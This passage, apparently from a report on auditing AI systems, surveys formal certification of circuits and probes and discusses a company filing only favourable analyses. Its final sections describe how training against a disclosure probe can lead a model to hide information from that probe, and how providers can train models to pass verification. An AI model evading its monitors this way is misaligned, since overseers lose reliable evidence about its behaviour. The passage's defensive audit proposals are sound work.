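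Other researchers have handled larger networks by proving narrower claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every image within a small distance of the test images. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, but on one dataset the search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

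*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves claims about a network on the scale of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. Somani used software to prove that, for 1,280 fixed prompts, a circuit with three connections always chooses correctly and that each connection is necessary for some of the prompts. But Somani first had to rebuild the network, removing its normalisation steps and replacing attention heads with short programs. The proof applies to the rebuilt version, so a company would have to deploy that version to benefit. On a very similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

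The largest network in this group is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that statements such as "this head attends most to the repeated name" hold under every small change to the numbers that represent the input. The paper tests two heads of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had given the same role in the indirect object circuit. Under very small changes, one head kept its target on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. An entry that gave both heads the same description would hide this difference.

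These certificates cover very little, though. Zhang and colleagues mostly used changes of up to 0.002, which is at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word. Beyond the first layer, they also rely partly on an error estimate from samples. They concern where a head attends, so they don't guarantee that the answer is accurate.

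Proofs would be most valuable for rare failures, which sampling can easily miss. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output by tracking how its activations are distributed from layer to layer. In some cases their method matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. It gives estimates rather than proofs, and the main results are for networks with random weights, so the broadband company cannot yet use it to find out how often its assistant will leak an address.

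An auditor can still prove something about PRIV-03's probe, because the probe is linear. With a threshold of 0.80, it raises a flag when w · h + b exceeds ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If no activation changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wᵢ|. The flag therefore survives every such change if

(w · h + b − 1.39) / Σ|wᵢ| > ε.

For a draft with a score of 2.39 and weights that add up to 50, the limit is 0.02. Somani uses the same kind of calculation for the last step of the network. An auditor can use it to prove that small rounding errors will not switch off a flag on a stored draft, but not that the probe will flag the next disclosure.

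### What the company has reason to file

All the checks start from entries that the company chose to write. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent analyses looking for things that are not there, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company files only that one, the auditor sees a good result and not the 19 others. A rerun on fresh data would probably expose the false result. But the company can also omit every unwelcome finding from a view whose entries are all true.

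The company should therefore keep a timestamped log of every analysis it starts, including the concern, the settings and the outcome. The auditor can ask for the results of a random sample from the log, and compare the log with computing job records to find unlogged analyses. Having the auditor choose some of the concerns also helps. The list of unaddressed concerns, which the third correspondence rule requires, makes it harder for the company to leave out an awkward question.

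Seth and Sankarapu describe three wider pressures that favour quick tests of behaviour over internal evidence: the race to release products, competition between countries, and the convenience of simple measures. They also point out that any verification scheme gives providers an incentive to pass it. A provider could train a model to have a neat circuit, or a representation that a probe reads easily, even if the model's behaviour in real use depends mainly on something else. They argue this from incentives and do not measure how often it happens.

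The problem can arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose the company's developers want fewer disclosures and add the probe's output to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average probe score on the assistant's drafts.

Training can lower the second term by making the assistant disclose less, which is what the developers want, or by moving the information to a direction that the probe does not measure. The probe's score improves by the same amount in both cases. Choosing between model versions by their probe scores has a similar, though probably weaker, effect.

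After such training, a low rate of alarms is poor evidence that disclosures are rare. An entry should state whether anyone used its probe to train the model, filter data or choose a version. The auditor can then count disclosures in the text and train a new probe on the current activations. If the new probe catches many disclosures that the old one misses, the old one is no longer a reliable monitor. The auditor can also keep one probe and its test drafts secret from the developers. The developers will still learn something about what the secret probe detects from each result they receive, so the auditor will need to replace it from time to time.
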